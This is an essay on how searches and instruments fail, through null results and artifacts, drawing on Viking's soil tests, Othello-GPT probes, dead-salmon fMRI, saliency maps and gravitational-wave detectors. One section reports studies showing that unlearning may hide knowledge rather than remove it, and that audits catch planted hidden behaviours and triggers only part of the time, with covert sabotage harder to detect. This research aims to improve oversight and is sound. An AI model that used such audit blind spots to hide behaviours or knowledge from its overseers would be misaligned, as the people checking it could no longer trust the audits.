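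In 2008 NASA's Phoenix lander found that Martian soil contains about 0.5% perchlorate, an oxygen-rich salt that is far scarcer in Earth's deserts. Perchlorate is fairly inert in the cold. *The Viking Biology Experiments on Mars revisited* (McKay, Quinn and Stoker, 2025) explains that Viking's ovens were hot enough to break it down, which releases reactive oxygen that burns organic matter before the instrument can detect it. *Perchlorate-Driven Combustion of Organic Matter During Pyrolysis-Gas Chromatography-Mass Spectrometry* (Royle, Oberlin and colleagues) describes laboratory studies of this combustion. Both Viking landers used the same method, so the second null result did little to confirm the first.

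Some researchers doubted the instrument before anyone knew about the perchlorate. Navarro-González, Navarro and colleagues (2006) warned that Viking's method might miss low levels of organic matter. They suggested that some of the carbon dioxide from the heated soil came from burned organic matter, in which case the soil could hold several orders of magnitude more organic matter than Viking's stated detection limit. After the Phoenix discovery, Navarro-González, Vargas and colleagues (2010), in *Reanalysis of the Viking results suggests perchlorate and organics at midlatitudes*, heated organic material with perchlorate and obtained chloromethane, one of the compounds Viking's team had attributed to contamination. Biemann and Bada (2011) disputed the reinterpretation in *Comment on "Reanalysis of the Viking results suggests perchlorate and organics at midlatitudes"*, and Navarro-González and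 McKay (2011) defended it in *Reply to comment by Biemann and Bada*.

Later evidence has mostly favoured the reanalysis. The Curiosity rover, which landed in 2012, also detected chlorinated compounds when it heated soil. Researchers at first traced the carbon in them to the rover's instrument, but Curiosity later found organic matter at many parts per million in the mudstone of an ancient lake. According to *An organics-forward approach to searching for life on Mars*, a re-examination of Viking's data also found traces of chlorobenzene, which probably formed when Martian organic matter reacted with such salts in the oven.

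Curiosity's success doesn't prove that the soil beside the Viking landers contained as much organic matter. *Origin of Life on Mars* lists other differences between the searches. Viking could scoop up only loose soil, which is more exposed to radiation and oxidation than the mudstone that Curiosity sampled. Its samples were a tenth the size of Curiosity's, and it held them at full heat for 30 seconds, while Curiosity heated its samples for hours. The organic compounds that Curiosity found were released only above 500 °C, the highest temperature Viking could reach, so Viking would probably have missed them even without perchlorate.

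Specialists now accept that Mars has organic matter, but they still disagree about what Viking's results imply about life there. Benner and colleagues argue that the misreading of the organic analysis cut short a debate that should have followed the positive results. They offer for debate the hypothesis that Martian microbes store oxygen to survive the night. McKay and colleagues reply that perchlorate can also explain the positive results. Cosmic rays turn some of it into hypochlorite, which releases carbon dioxide from the nutrients without microbes. Laboratories have not reproduced the soil's loss of activity after 141 Martian days in storage, but McKay and colleagues think the hypochlorite could have decayed in that time.

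The chemical explanation seems stronger, because it relies on a substance that Mars is known to have. By the formula, the discovery of perchlorate can at most restore the earlier belief in life. Someone who learns that d was 0.05 and not 0.9 should raise their estimate of the chance of life from 4% to 29%, still below the 30% they started with. Only other evidence could raise it further.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

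Interpretability researchers had a similar experience with a small network that plays Othello. In this game, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, never the rules or a picture of the board. On games it had not seen, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

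To test whether the network represents the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums, was wrong on at least 20% of squares, hardly better than its error of about 27% on an untrained network. A more flexible probe, itself a small neural network, reduced the error to 1.7%. The team concluded that if the network represents the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form".

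*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network but labelled discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by colour. The accuracy of the linear probes rose from about 75% with the colour labels to 99.6% with the new ones.

A little algebra explains why the coding matters so much. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. Suppose that the network stores m and t, and a linear probe computes the score

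s = am + bt + c

which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores for the two black cases, m = t = 1 and m = t = −1, add up to 2c. The scores for the two white cases also add up to 2c. That number would have to be both positive and negative, so no choice of a, b and c works. The probe can still tell empty squares from occupied ones, which probably accounts for much of its 75%.

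The linear probe therefore had very little power to detect the board under one coding and almost perfect power under another, in the same network. Anyone who had tried only linear probes with black and white labels might have concluded that the network represented little about the board. Li and colleagues avoided that mistake by trying a more flexible probe. But they still generalised too far when they took the linear probe's failure with those labels to mean that the board was not represented linearly in any simple way.

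Li and colleagues checked that the flexible probe was not computing the board state itself by applying it to an untrained network, where its error stayed at about 26%. They also altered activations so that the probe's output showed a flipped disc, and the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream. The predictions then averaged 0.10 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, down from 2.72 without the intervention.

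Later work supports the linear reading. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the relative coding works even in a single-layer network, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found further evidence of a board representation in larger models from several families. By the time of *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), researchers were using the linear board as a starting point for new work. But the linear board does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the network often determines the legal moves before it has finished computing the board.

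### When a model seems to have forgotten

A low test score can also be a null result. Developers sometimes use a kind of training called unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, then test it on the subject. If it answers badly, they may conclude that the knowledge is gone. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) used a companion paper's single-neuron methods to look inside models trained this way. It found that most of the unlearning methods tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

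Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reached a similar conclusion a week later from a controlled study of models' answers. Standard tests suggested that models had forgotten, but the results changed when the researchers varied the questions.

Unlearning differs from the other cases, such as Viking's tests of Martian soil, because it can weaken the test used to check it. Unlearning often trains a model directly to do badly on questions like those in the test, so the score falls whether or not the knowledge is gone. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the knowledge remains. If the test would detect remaining knowledge 90% of the time, a low score reduces that chance to 9%. If the training has cut the detection rate to 10%, the same score reduces it only to 47%.

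Hiding knowledge may still be worth doing, since it makes casual misuse harder. Shone and Dunlap's result covers only particular methods on models with public weights, so other methods may remove more knowledge.

### Measuring detection power with planted items

The most direct way to measure d is to plant known items and count how many the search finds. If it finds k out of n, the estimate of d is k/n. Small trials give imprecise estimates, even when the search finds every item. A search with a detection power of 0.86 has about a 5% chance of finding 20 planted items out of 20, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. A searcher who has found all 20 can therefore be reasonably confident only that d is at least 0.86.

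Shone and Dunlap ran a trial of this kind on audits of language models, described in 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026). They assembled 68 modified models, 58 of which had a hidden behaviour, such as a false belief or a secret word. The other ten were clean, which allows a check for false alarms. An AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined each model without knowing how it had been trained. It identified the hidden behaviour in 40% of audits when it could see only the model's outputs, and in 75% when it also had readings from neurons and a tool for steering the model. If we use those rates as d, an auditor who starts with a 30% probability that a model has a hidden behaviour and finds nothing should lower it to about 20% with outputs alone and about 10% with the extra tools.

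Such averages hide large differences between items. One model would talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings still identified it in all three attempts.

Planted items also have to resemble the real ones. Biemann's meteorite and Antarctic soil contained organic matter but not Martian levels of perchlorate, so they showed how well the instrument could detect organic matter in those samples but not in Martian soil. Chemists can guard against this by adding a known quantity of a substance to the sample they are testing. If Viking had added a measured dose of an organic compound to Martian soil before heating it, much of the dose would probably have gone missing, and the team would have had reason to distrust the null result.

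Auditors of AI face the same difficulty. In January 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, but that one that does so covertly may be harder to catch. In Shone and Dunlap's trial, researchers added the hidden behaviours by further training, and the neuron-based method compares a modified model with the original. If a behaviour arose during a model's original training, there would be no earlier version to compare, so the chance of detecting it could be well below 75%.

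## When the instrument creates what it shows

A search can also fail by finding something that is not there. Researchers can measure how often an instrument misses things by planting known items, but to measure its false positives they have to test it on something they know is empty. They have sometimes done this only after years of publishing results.

### Artifacts and other errors

An artifact is a pattern in a reading that comes from the instrument or the analysis and not from the object. It differs from noise, from miscalibration and from a correct reading that someone misinterprets. Suppose that an instrument measures a quantity x and gives the reading

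r = gx + b + e

The noise, e, varies at random, so averaging 100 readings makes it about ten times smaller. The factor g is the instrument's sensitivity. If users assume the wrong value of g, the instrument is miscalibrated, but its readings still change with the object, and users can correct them after measuring something of known size. The instrument itself adds b, which averaging does not remove. Users can subtract b if it is a fixed number, such as the two kilograms that a badly adjusted scale shows with nobody on it. When b has a shape that people mistake for part of the object, it is called an artifact.

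A reading can be misinterpreted without any of these errors. Viking's instrument did detect two chlorine compounds on Mars, and its team probably made only the opposite mistake, treating a real signal as an artifact, when it blamed contamination from Earth.

### The disks of stars

Through a good small telescope, a bright star looks like a tiny round disk. The German astronomer Simon Marius described these disks in 1614 and took them for the bodies of the stars, as Galileo soon did. Marius also thought they counted against Copernicus. Graney (2015) reconstructs his reasons in *The Telescope Speaks for Tycho*.

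The main rival to Copernicus's system was by then Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles a motionless Earth. The two systems predict the same appearances for the Sun, Moon and planets, so only observations of the stars could decide between them. If Earth moves, the stars should seem to shift over the year, an effect called parallax. Nobody could detect a shift, so Copernicans had to place the stars extremely far away. But a star that far away would have to be enormous to still look like a disk.

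How enormous depends on two angles. Let α be the star's apparent width, and let p be the largest yearly shift that astronomers could have missed. Earth's orbit, viewed from the star, spans at most the angle p, so

width of star / width of Earth's orbit ≥ α / p

whatever the star's distance. The Italian astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli measured Sirius at 18 arcseconds, an arcsecond being 1/3,600 of a degree. If astronomers would have noticed any shift above 10 arcseconds, Sirius had to be at least 1.8 times as wide as Earth's whole orbit. It is actually less than twice as wide as the Sun. In Tycho's system, where the stars lay just beyond Saturn, Riccioli calculated that none was more than 18 times as wide as Earth.

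*Riccioli Measures the Stars* (Graney, 2010) describes how carefully Riccioli made these measurements. He and a colleague drew Jupiter and Saturn to scale, compared each star with the drawings, and had other observers repeat the work. Their estimates agreed closely. He also suspected that a Copernican astronomer who had published smaller disks was biased. But every observer used a telescope, so their agreement could not reveal an effect that all telescopes share.

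Galileo used the disks to defend Copernicus, but his notes contained a problem for that argument. In 1617 he recorded that Mizar, in the Great Bear, is a pair of stars with disks 6 and 4 arcseconds wide, 15 arcseconds apart. The Sun looks about 1,800 arcseconds wide, so if both stars were the Sun's actual size, they would be 300 and 450 times as far away as the Sun. They would shift relative to each other by more than 200 arcseconds within months if the Earth moved, but no such shift appears. Graney (2009) concludes in *How Marius Was Right and Galileo Was Wrong* that anyone who followed the telescopic evidence strictly would have favoured some version of Tycho's system.

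The disks come from diffraction, the spreading of light waves as they pass through an opening. In 1835 George Airy calculated that a telescope turns a point of light into a round spot surrounded by faint rings. If the opening has a radius of *a* inches, the spot's brightness falls to half its peak at 1.17/*a* arcseconds from the centre, and to a tenth at 1.97/*a*. Riccioli narrowed his telescope's opening until the rings disappeared. Graney thinks its radius was then about a quarter of an inch. Through that opening, a faint star visible only down to half its peak brightness would look 9 arcseconds wide, and a bright one visible down to a tenth would look 16. Brighter stars therefore had larger disks, as they might if the disks were the stars' real bodies.

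Astronomers had begun to doubt the disks long before Airy explained them. *On the telescopic disks of stars* (Graney and Grayson, 2010) traces the main tests. In 1659 Christiaan Huygens reported that a piece of smoked glass made the disks shrink, though John Flamsteed objected that the soot might just be blocking most of the rays. In 1720 Edmond Halley made an argument that required no change to the telescope. When the Moon passes in front of a bright star, the star disappears at once, but a disk of 4 arcseconds would take about seven seconds to fade, since the Moon moves about half an arcsecond per second. William Herschel later found that widening the telescope's opening made the disks smaller, which it could not do to the stars themselves.

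The same telescopes gave roughly correct sizes for Jupiter, whose disk is much wider than the spot, but being accurate on planets did not guarantee that they would measure stars correctly.

### Mesosomes

Electron microscopes work in a vacuum, so biologists have to preserve cells before looking at them. In the 1950s they usually did this by chemical fixation, soaking the cells in a substance such as osmium tetroxide to harden their contents. They saw bag-shaped folds of membrane in some bacteria and took them for a new organelle, which they named the mesosome. Its proposed functions included a role in cell division.

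By the early 1980s most microbiologists had concluded that mesosomes were artifacts of preparation. Bacteria frozen rapidly, without chemicals, had few or no mesosomes, while chemically fixed bacteria of the same species had many. One proposed explanation was that fixation makes the cell's DNA contract and pull inward on the membrane attached to it.

Philosophers of science still disagree about what persuaded the microbiologists. Many scientists rely on robustness, the principle that a result deserves belief when several independent methods produce it. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that mesosomes discredit this principle, because for 15 years microscopists had treated images from a variety of techniques as evidence that mesosomes were real. Culp replied in *Defending Robustness* (1994, online 2022) that the evidence against mesosomes was more robust once one considered how the techniques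 differed. Robert Hudson argued that microbiologists first established which way of preparing cells was reliable and then believed what it showed, rather than counting how many methods agreed. Rasmussen answered in 2001 that the microbiologists' standards had kept changing, as he thinks standards do in all experimental work, and Hudson disputed that too.

Culp seems right that the early agreement was weaker than it looked. Most of the techniques that showed large mesosomes exposed the cells to chemicals first, so they were no more independent than Riccioli's observers. But a shared cause is hard to recognise before someone suspects it, which limits how much the principle could have helped in 1960. Hudson's account also explains why counting methods was not enough, since freezing might have destroyed real mesosomes and microbiologists needed a reason to trust frozen cells over fixed ones.

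### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen levels, which rise and fall with brain activity. It divides the scanned volume into small blocks called voxels, and researchers test whether the signal in each one differs between conditions, such as looking at pictures and resting. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes such an experiment on a dead fish. The researchers showed the salmon 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Their analysis found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column.

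The explanation is arithmetic. The team called a voxel active if chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in a thousand. A typical scan contains 130,000 voxels, so a scan of pure noise should produce about

130,000 × 0.001 = 130

active voxels. Neighbouring voxels resemble each other, partly because researchers smooth the data, so the false ones tend to form clusters that look like brain regions. The team also required at least three voxels in a cluster, but that did not help enough. The scanner had recorded ordinary noise, and the analysis turned it into an artifact by keeping only the extremes.

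When Bennett and colleagues applied standard corrections for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at settings five times more lenient than usual. Every major software package already included such corrections, yet 26% of the relevant fMRI papers in *NeuroImage* in 2008 and 79% of presenters at one conference session had not used them. The team suspected that researchers feared losing real results. This fear has some basis, because a stricter threshold also makes real effects harder to detect.

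Corrections can also fail. In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson took scans of 499 healthy people at rest and analysed random groups of the scans as if the people had been doing a task. When they used common software to test whole clusters of voxels, methods set to give a false alarm in 5% of analyses gave one in up to 70%. The salmon study showed the danger of skipping a correction, but many researchers affected by this second problem had applied one.

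### Saliency maps that ignore the network

Neural networks allow an unusually good version of the dead salmon test. Researchers can replace a network's weights with random numbers, which removes everything it has learned, and apply the same tool again.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested tools that highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's answer. The simplest such map shows the gradient, which is how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score for the chosen answer. A popular variant, Guided Backpropagation, discards negative values while working back through the network, and its pictures look much cleaner.

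The team took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and randomised its weights in 17 stages, starting from the output. The plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but the Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same even when the whole network was random. In the maps from some other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible, but whether a given pixel counted for or against the answer was no longer related to the original map.

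In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images. The network memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the digit's shape explained the network's answer.

These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a network. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a one-layer network that slides a small filter across the image. The gradient at each pixel depends on which nearby units are switched on. Across a uniform area, the units are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, different units are switched on, so the gradient changes and the edge shows up in the map whether or not the network has learned anything.

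Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the test images were too easy. If a picture contains one digit on a black background, a correct map of a trained network highlights the digit, and so may a correct map of a random one. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one task, each image paired a photograph that determined the label, such as an espresso, with one that did not, such as a baboon. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso in a network trained on the task, and both photographs in a random network.

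So the method does depend on the network, at least on some tasks, and the 2018 results do not justify abandoning it. But if a random network would have produced the same map, those results undermine any claim that the map shows what a network has learned.

### Readable features in random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders, which are learned dictionaries that rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few features. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and compared each trained model with versions whose weights were all random, or all random except in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Another control kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so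 the input carried no consistent information about words.

The team trained a separate autoencoder for each layer it studied and sampled 100 features from each. Another language model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to classify whether highlighted words in other passages had activated the feature. The team counted a feature as interpretable if these classifications were accurate.

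In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The control with meaningless input scored close to chance, so the test was not passing everything. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained version. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer models also found a clear gap.

The features themselves differed. In random networks, many responded to a single token, such as "trainers" or "papers". To measure this, the team used entropy. If a fraction pᵢ of a feature's total activation falls on token i, the entropy is

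H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, where some features responded to many different words with a shared meaning, but it stayed low in random models. The standard score didn't reflect this difference because a feature that detects one word is very easy to describe.

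One possible reason why random networks have readable features is that they preserve structure in their input. Suppose that each input vector x is a sum of a few directions out of a long list. If the columns of a table D hold the directions, and a list z, mostly zeros, holds the amount of each, then x = Dz. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the list z is the same and still mostly zeros. An autoencoder can therefore recover from the output much of what it could have recovered from the input. Random networks may also add sparse structure of their own. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that passing data through a random network can make the data look sparser. They leave open which explanation matters more in language models.

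Either way, the "papers" feature in a random network is real, unlike the salmon's apparent brain activity, because the word was in the text and the activations carry information about it. But the feature is not evidence that the network had learned something.

### What a random-network control can show

Random networks can be used as a formal test, which Méloux and colleagues describe in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). A researcher applies a tool to the trained network and records a score T, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher then applies the same tool to B random networks and counts how many, k, score at least T. The result is a p-value, the probability of doing so well if training made no difference:

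p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT, an older language model, with probes trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random networks only at the middle layers. A random network still passes on which words are in a sentence, and the probe itself can learn that "the" is a determiner or, presumably, that "awful" suggests a bad review.

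BERT's other layers may still contain information about grammar. The test measures what a trained network adds to the information that survives in a random one. Failure to beat the random networks also doesn't rule out a modest improvement, which the test may have had little power to detect if it used few networks or few sentences.

What a randomisation test shows depends on which parts of the network are randomised. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues trained probes on a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They randomised the model's layers but kept its trained table of token vectors. A probe using the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and one using the output of the random layers explained about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, but most of the geography was already in the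 token vectors. Training had produced those vectors, so the partly random network still contained learned information. Testing whether the model had learned any geography would have required randomising the vectors too.

A higher score on a trained network than on a random one shows that training affected the score, but not that the network uses the information or that the researcher has described it correctly.

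### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues argue that artifacts of this kind are part of a larger problem. Researchers usually present an explanation of a network as a discovery. They propose instead treating it as a statistical estimate that depends on limited data and assumptions, reporting its uncertainty, and testing it against alternatives.

On this view, a researcher first decides which questions an explanation should answer, for instance what the network would output if someone switched off a certain neuron. The researcher also decides what form explanations may take and how to measure their errors. Each candidate explanation E then has an average error

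L(E) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, E's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. If exactly one candidate has the lowest error, the explanation is identifiable. If several tie, the data cannot determine which is right, and collecting more answers to the same questions will not help.

In the paper's small example, a network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher tests whether a part of the network is responsible for the output by setting everything outside that part to 0 and checking whether the output is still correct. Unit A alone, unit B alone, and both together all pass this test. Preferring the simplest explanation makes the problem worse, because it rules out the correct answer, "both", and leaves a tie between two wrong ones.

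A different intervention distinguishes the explanations. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, whereas it would output 0 if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 instead also produces 1, which rules out the explanation that only A matters. Only the explanation that includes both units predicts every result. Large networks contain backup pathways of this kind and sometimes compensate when a researcher removes a component, but nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations.

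A random-network control would not have caught this error. The explanation "Unit A produces the output" fits the trained network perfectly and would fit few random ones, so it would pass the control while leaving out half of the mechanism. The control detects patterns that would appear without training. Ruling out rival explanations of a trained network requires further interventions on that network.

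Some researchers hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that their job is to find it. Méloux and colleagues reply that this makes identifiability more important, because the evidence has to distinguish the true algorithm from its rivals. Others expect better tools to solve the problem without a general theory. Méloux and colleagues respond that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on the complexity of probes, were statistical remedies introduced one at a time. They acknowledge that, under their proposal, a researcher can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation. Stating the choice lets readers notice this but does not prevent it. They also do not want these standards to apply to exploratory work, where researchers are looking for hypotheses rather than testing them.

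## How a new instrument earns trust

A control such as a random network can show that a reading is worthless, but a reading that passes the control can still be wrong. To confirm a reading, researchers usually compare the instrument with one they already trust. This is difficult with a new kind of instrument, because it is meant to detect what no other instrument can.

### The experimenter's regress

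The physicist Joseph Weber faced this difficulty when he tried to detect gravitational waves, the tiny distortions of space that Einstein's theory predicts. His detector was a large aluminium bar, hung in a vacuum on supports that kept out vibration. A passing wave should make the bar ring very slightly, and crystals attached to it turned any ringing into an electrical signal. Since noise also makes a bar ring, Weber compared two bars in different places and looked for peaks that occurred together. He repeated the comparison with a time delay to learn how often peaks coincide by chance. In 1969 he announced that he was detecting about seven peaks a day.

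Many physicists doubted Weber, partly because the amount of gravitational radiation he reported implied that the universe would soon burn itself up. Six other experiments found no waves, but Weber criticised all six, and his critics found fault with five.

The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the physicists involved and described the dispute in his book *Changing Order* (1985). He argued that physicists need a good detector to find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth. But a good detector gives the correct result, and the correct result depends on whether they do. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. It isn't a problem when everyone knows what a working instrument should do, as with a laser, but nobody knew how many gravitational waves a working detector should find.

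Collins found that physicists judged one another's experiments partly by a university's prestige, the experimenter's personality, or even nationality. He concluded that no set of scientific criteria could settle the matter. In *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of seminar slides on Collins's chapter, Feiten points out that this conclusion doesn't follow, because physicists may use unscientific criteria even when scientific ones exist. In Collins's account, no single result was decisive, and the controversy ended when one physicist's forceful published attack led others to see the negative results as conclusive.

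### Franklin's reply

The philosopher Allan Franklin thinks the physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim. *Experiment in Physics* (1998), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he co-wrote, lists them. Weber's critics exchanged data and programs and checked each other's results. They mostly used a different algorithm from his, so they ran his on their own data too, and still found nothing. They sent test pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them, whereas Weber's procedure missed such pulses. Weber also admitted to a programming error that had created false coincidences, and he once reported coincidences between two records made four hours apart.

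The test pulses look like the best way out of the circle, but they work only if a bar responds to them as it would to a gravitational wave. The critics' electrostatic pulses pushed on one end of the bar, while a gravitational wave would act on all of it. Because of this difference, one researcher calibrated a detector with gravity itself, using a small rotating bar. Weber also argued in his defence that if his algorithm was better at finding real waves but worse at finding short test pulses, the waves could not be short pulses. The critics looked for longer pulses too and found none.

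Collins is right that a determined defender can always question a test signal. But each defence of Weber's result needed a further assumption about the waves, and these assumptions had little support apart from the result itself. The gravitational waves that physicists finally detected in 2015, with laser instruments, were far too weak for Weber's bars to have registered. In 2010, a few insiders on the same project had tested it by secretly moving the detectors' mirrors to imitate a wave. Their colleagues found the signal and wrote a paper about it before learning that it had been planted.

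Franklin's general answer to Collins is a list of strategies that physicists use to argue for a result. The encyclopedia gives seven:

- Check that the instrument reproduces something familiar. A new spectrometer should find the well-known lines in the light of hydrogen.
- Check that it reproduces artifacts that ought to be there. If a chemist mixes a sample into an oil paste, the oil's spectrum should appear as well.
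- Rule out other explanations. Scientists who reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings excluded faulty data transmission, lightning and dust.
- Argue from the pattern in the results. Robert Millikan observed between one and two thousand changes in the charge on oil drops, and every one was a small multiple of the same quantity.
- Compare the results with a well-supported theory of the phenomenon. Two experiments put the mass of the W boson, a subatomic particle, at 81 and 80 units, and theory had predicted 82.
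- Use an instrument whose own workings rest on a well-supported theory, such as the electron microscope.
- Use statistics. Particle physicists in the 1960s raised their threshold for a new particle from three standard deviations to four, because they drew so many graphs each year that chance alone would probably produce a bump of three.

The encyclopedia adds to these two strategies from the philosopher Ian Hacking, intervening on the object and looking at it with a different kind of instrument. Franklin doesn't claim that any of them guarantees a correct result, and physicists have applied them to results that later turned out to be wrong.

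### Known targets

Galileo first won trust for the telescope by pointing it at things people could check. In 1609 he showed Venetian senators ships that would not be visible to the naked eye for another two hours. In 1611 guests at a banquet on a hill in Rome used his telescope to read an inscription on the Lateran palace, about three kilometres away, that anyone could walk over and check.

Galileo's contemporaries could not check the telescope's view of Jupiter by going there. Martin Horky, who attended Galileo's demonstration of the telescope in Bologna in 1610, wrote to Johannes Kepler that it worked wonderfully on Earth but gave false views of the heavens, making single stars look double. His complaint was reasonable because most philosophers then taught that the heavens consist of a different substance from the Earth. It was also partly correct, since telescopes did give stars false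 disks.

The behaviour of the spots of light near Jupiter could settle whether they were moons, which testing the telescope on buildings could not do. Callisto, the outermost of the four moons Galileo saw, orbits 4.46 times as far from Jupiter as Io, the innermost, and takes 9.43 times as long to go round. By Kepler's third law, the cube of the first number should equal the square of the second, and both are about 89. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, a poor telescope might produce spots of light, but it would hardly produce spots that eclipse one another's light and obey Kepler's law.

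In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) compare interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without ever being able to point it at a familiar shape. Their software, also called Tracr, provides networks whose workings are already known. It converts a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer that runs it, without any training. One such program computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx" it should return 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP layer marks each letter with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't, and an attention layer then averages the marks. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, and an interpretability tool that works should find both the one that holds the mark and the one that holds the fraction.

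Horky's objection has some force here. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. Lindner and colleagues themselves call such tests a minimum bar.

In one of their experiments, even a small amount of training made the answer key unreliable. They compressed the residual stream of compiled networks into fewer dimensions by training a single table of weights and leaving the rest fixed. A network that sorts numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but its intermediate states no longer matched those of the original. The compiled network had recorded each number's destination by switching on one of several slots, while the compressed one seemed to record it as the size of a single value.

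To try to make realistic networks whose workings were already known, Gupta and colleagues trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. During training, they copied a component's value from one input into the calculation for another, and rewarded the network if its output changed as the known circuit's would. In an earlier version of this method, components outside the circuit could still influence the output, so the team also penalised the network whenever swapping the value of one of those components changed the output.

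They then used 16 of the networks to compare five tools that search for circuits. ACDC, which finds important connections by intervening on them, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. But the ranking may partly reflect how the team planted the circuits. Subnetwork Probing relies on gradients, which were unusually small in these networks, so it might do better on an ordinary network. The gradients may have been small because training had continued until every swap gave the right result.

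Each of these transformers also performs only one small task. Gupta and colleagues argue that a tool which fails on them will fail on large models too. But a tool that succeeds on them may still fail on large models, so the benchmark is better for rejecting tools than for approving them.

To test sparse autoencoders against a known answer, researchers usually make artificial data by adding up features they chose. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov tested four leading designs this way in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Three of the designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well from the wrong features.

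A defender could reply that the artificial data was unlike a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) agree in *SynthSAEBench* that most artificial tests have been too small and unrealistic, so they built a larger one whose features overlap, occur together and form hierarchies, as features in language models seem to. Autoencoders showed several of the same faults on this data as on real models, including good reconstruction despite poor features. This is among the better answers to Horky's objection, because an instrument that makes the same mistakes on artificial and real targets probably works the same way on both, though the mistakes could still have different causes.

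### Calibration

Radiocarbon dating, which Willard Libby and his colleagues developed in the late 1940s, began with tests on objects of known age. Living things take in carbon from the air, including a little that is radioactive. After they die, half of the radioactive part decays every 5,730 years. If a fraction f of it remains, the age in years is

t = 8,267 × ln(1/f)

where 8,267 is 5,730 divided by the natural logarithm of 2. Libby's team dated old tree rings and wood from Egyptian tombs, and the results were close enough to the known ages for archaeologists to adopt the method.

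The formula assumes that the air has always contained the same share of radiocarbon. By the early 1960s, it was giving dates for samples from early Egypt that were several centuries too young. Libby suggested in 1963 that the historians' dates might be too old. A disagreement between an instrument and a known answer doesn't by itself show which is wrong, so even this well-tested method ran into Collins's circle again.

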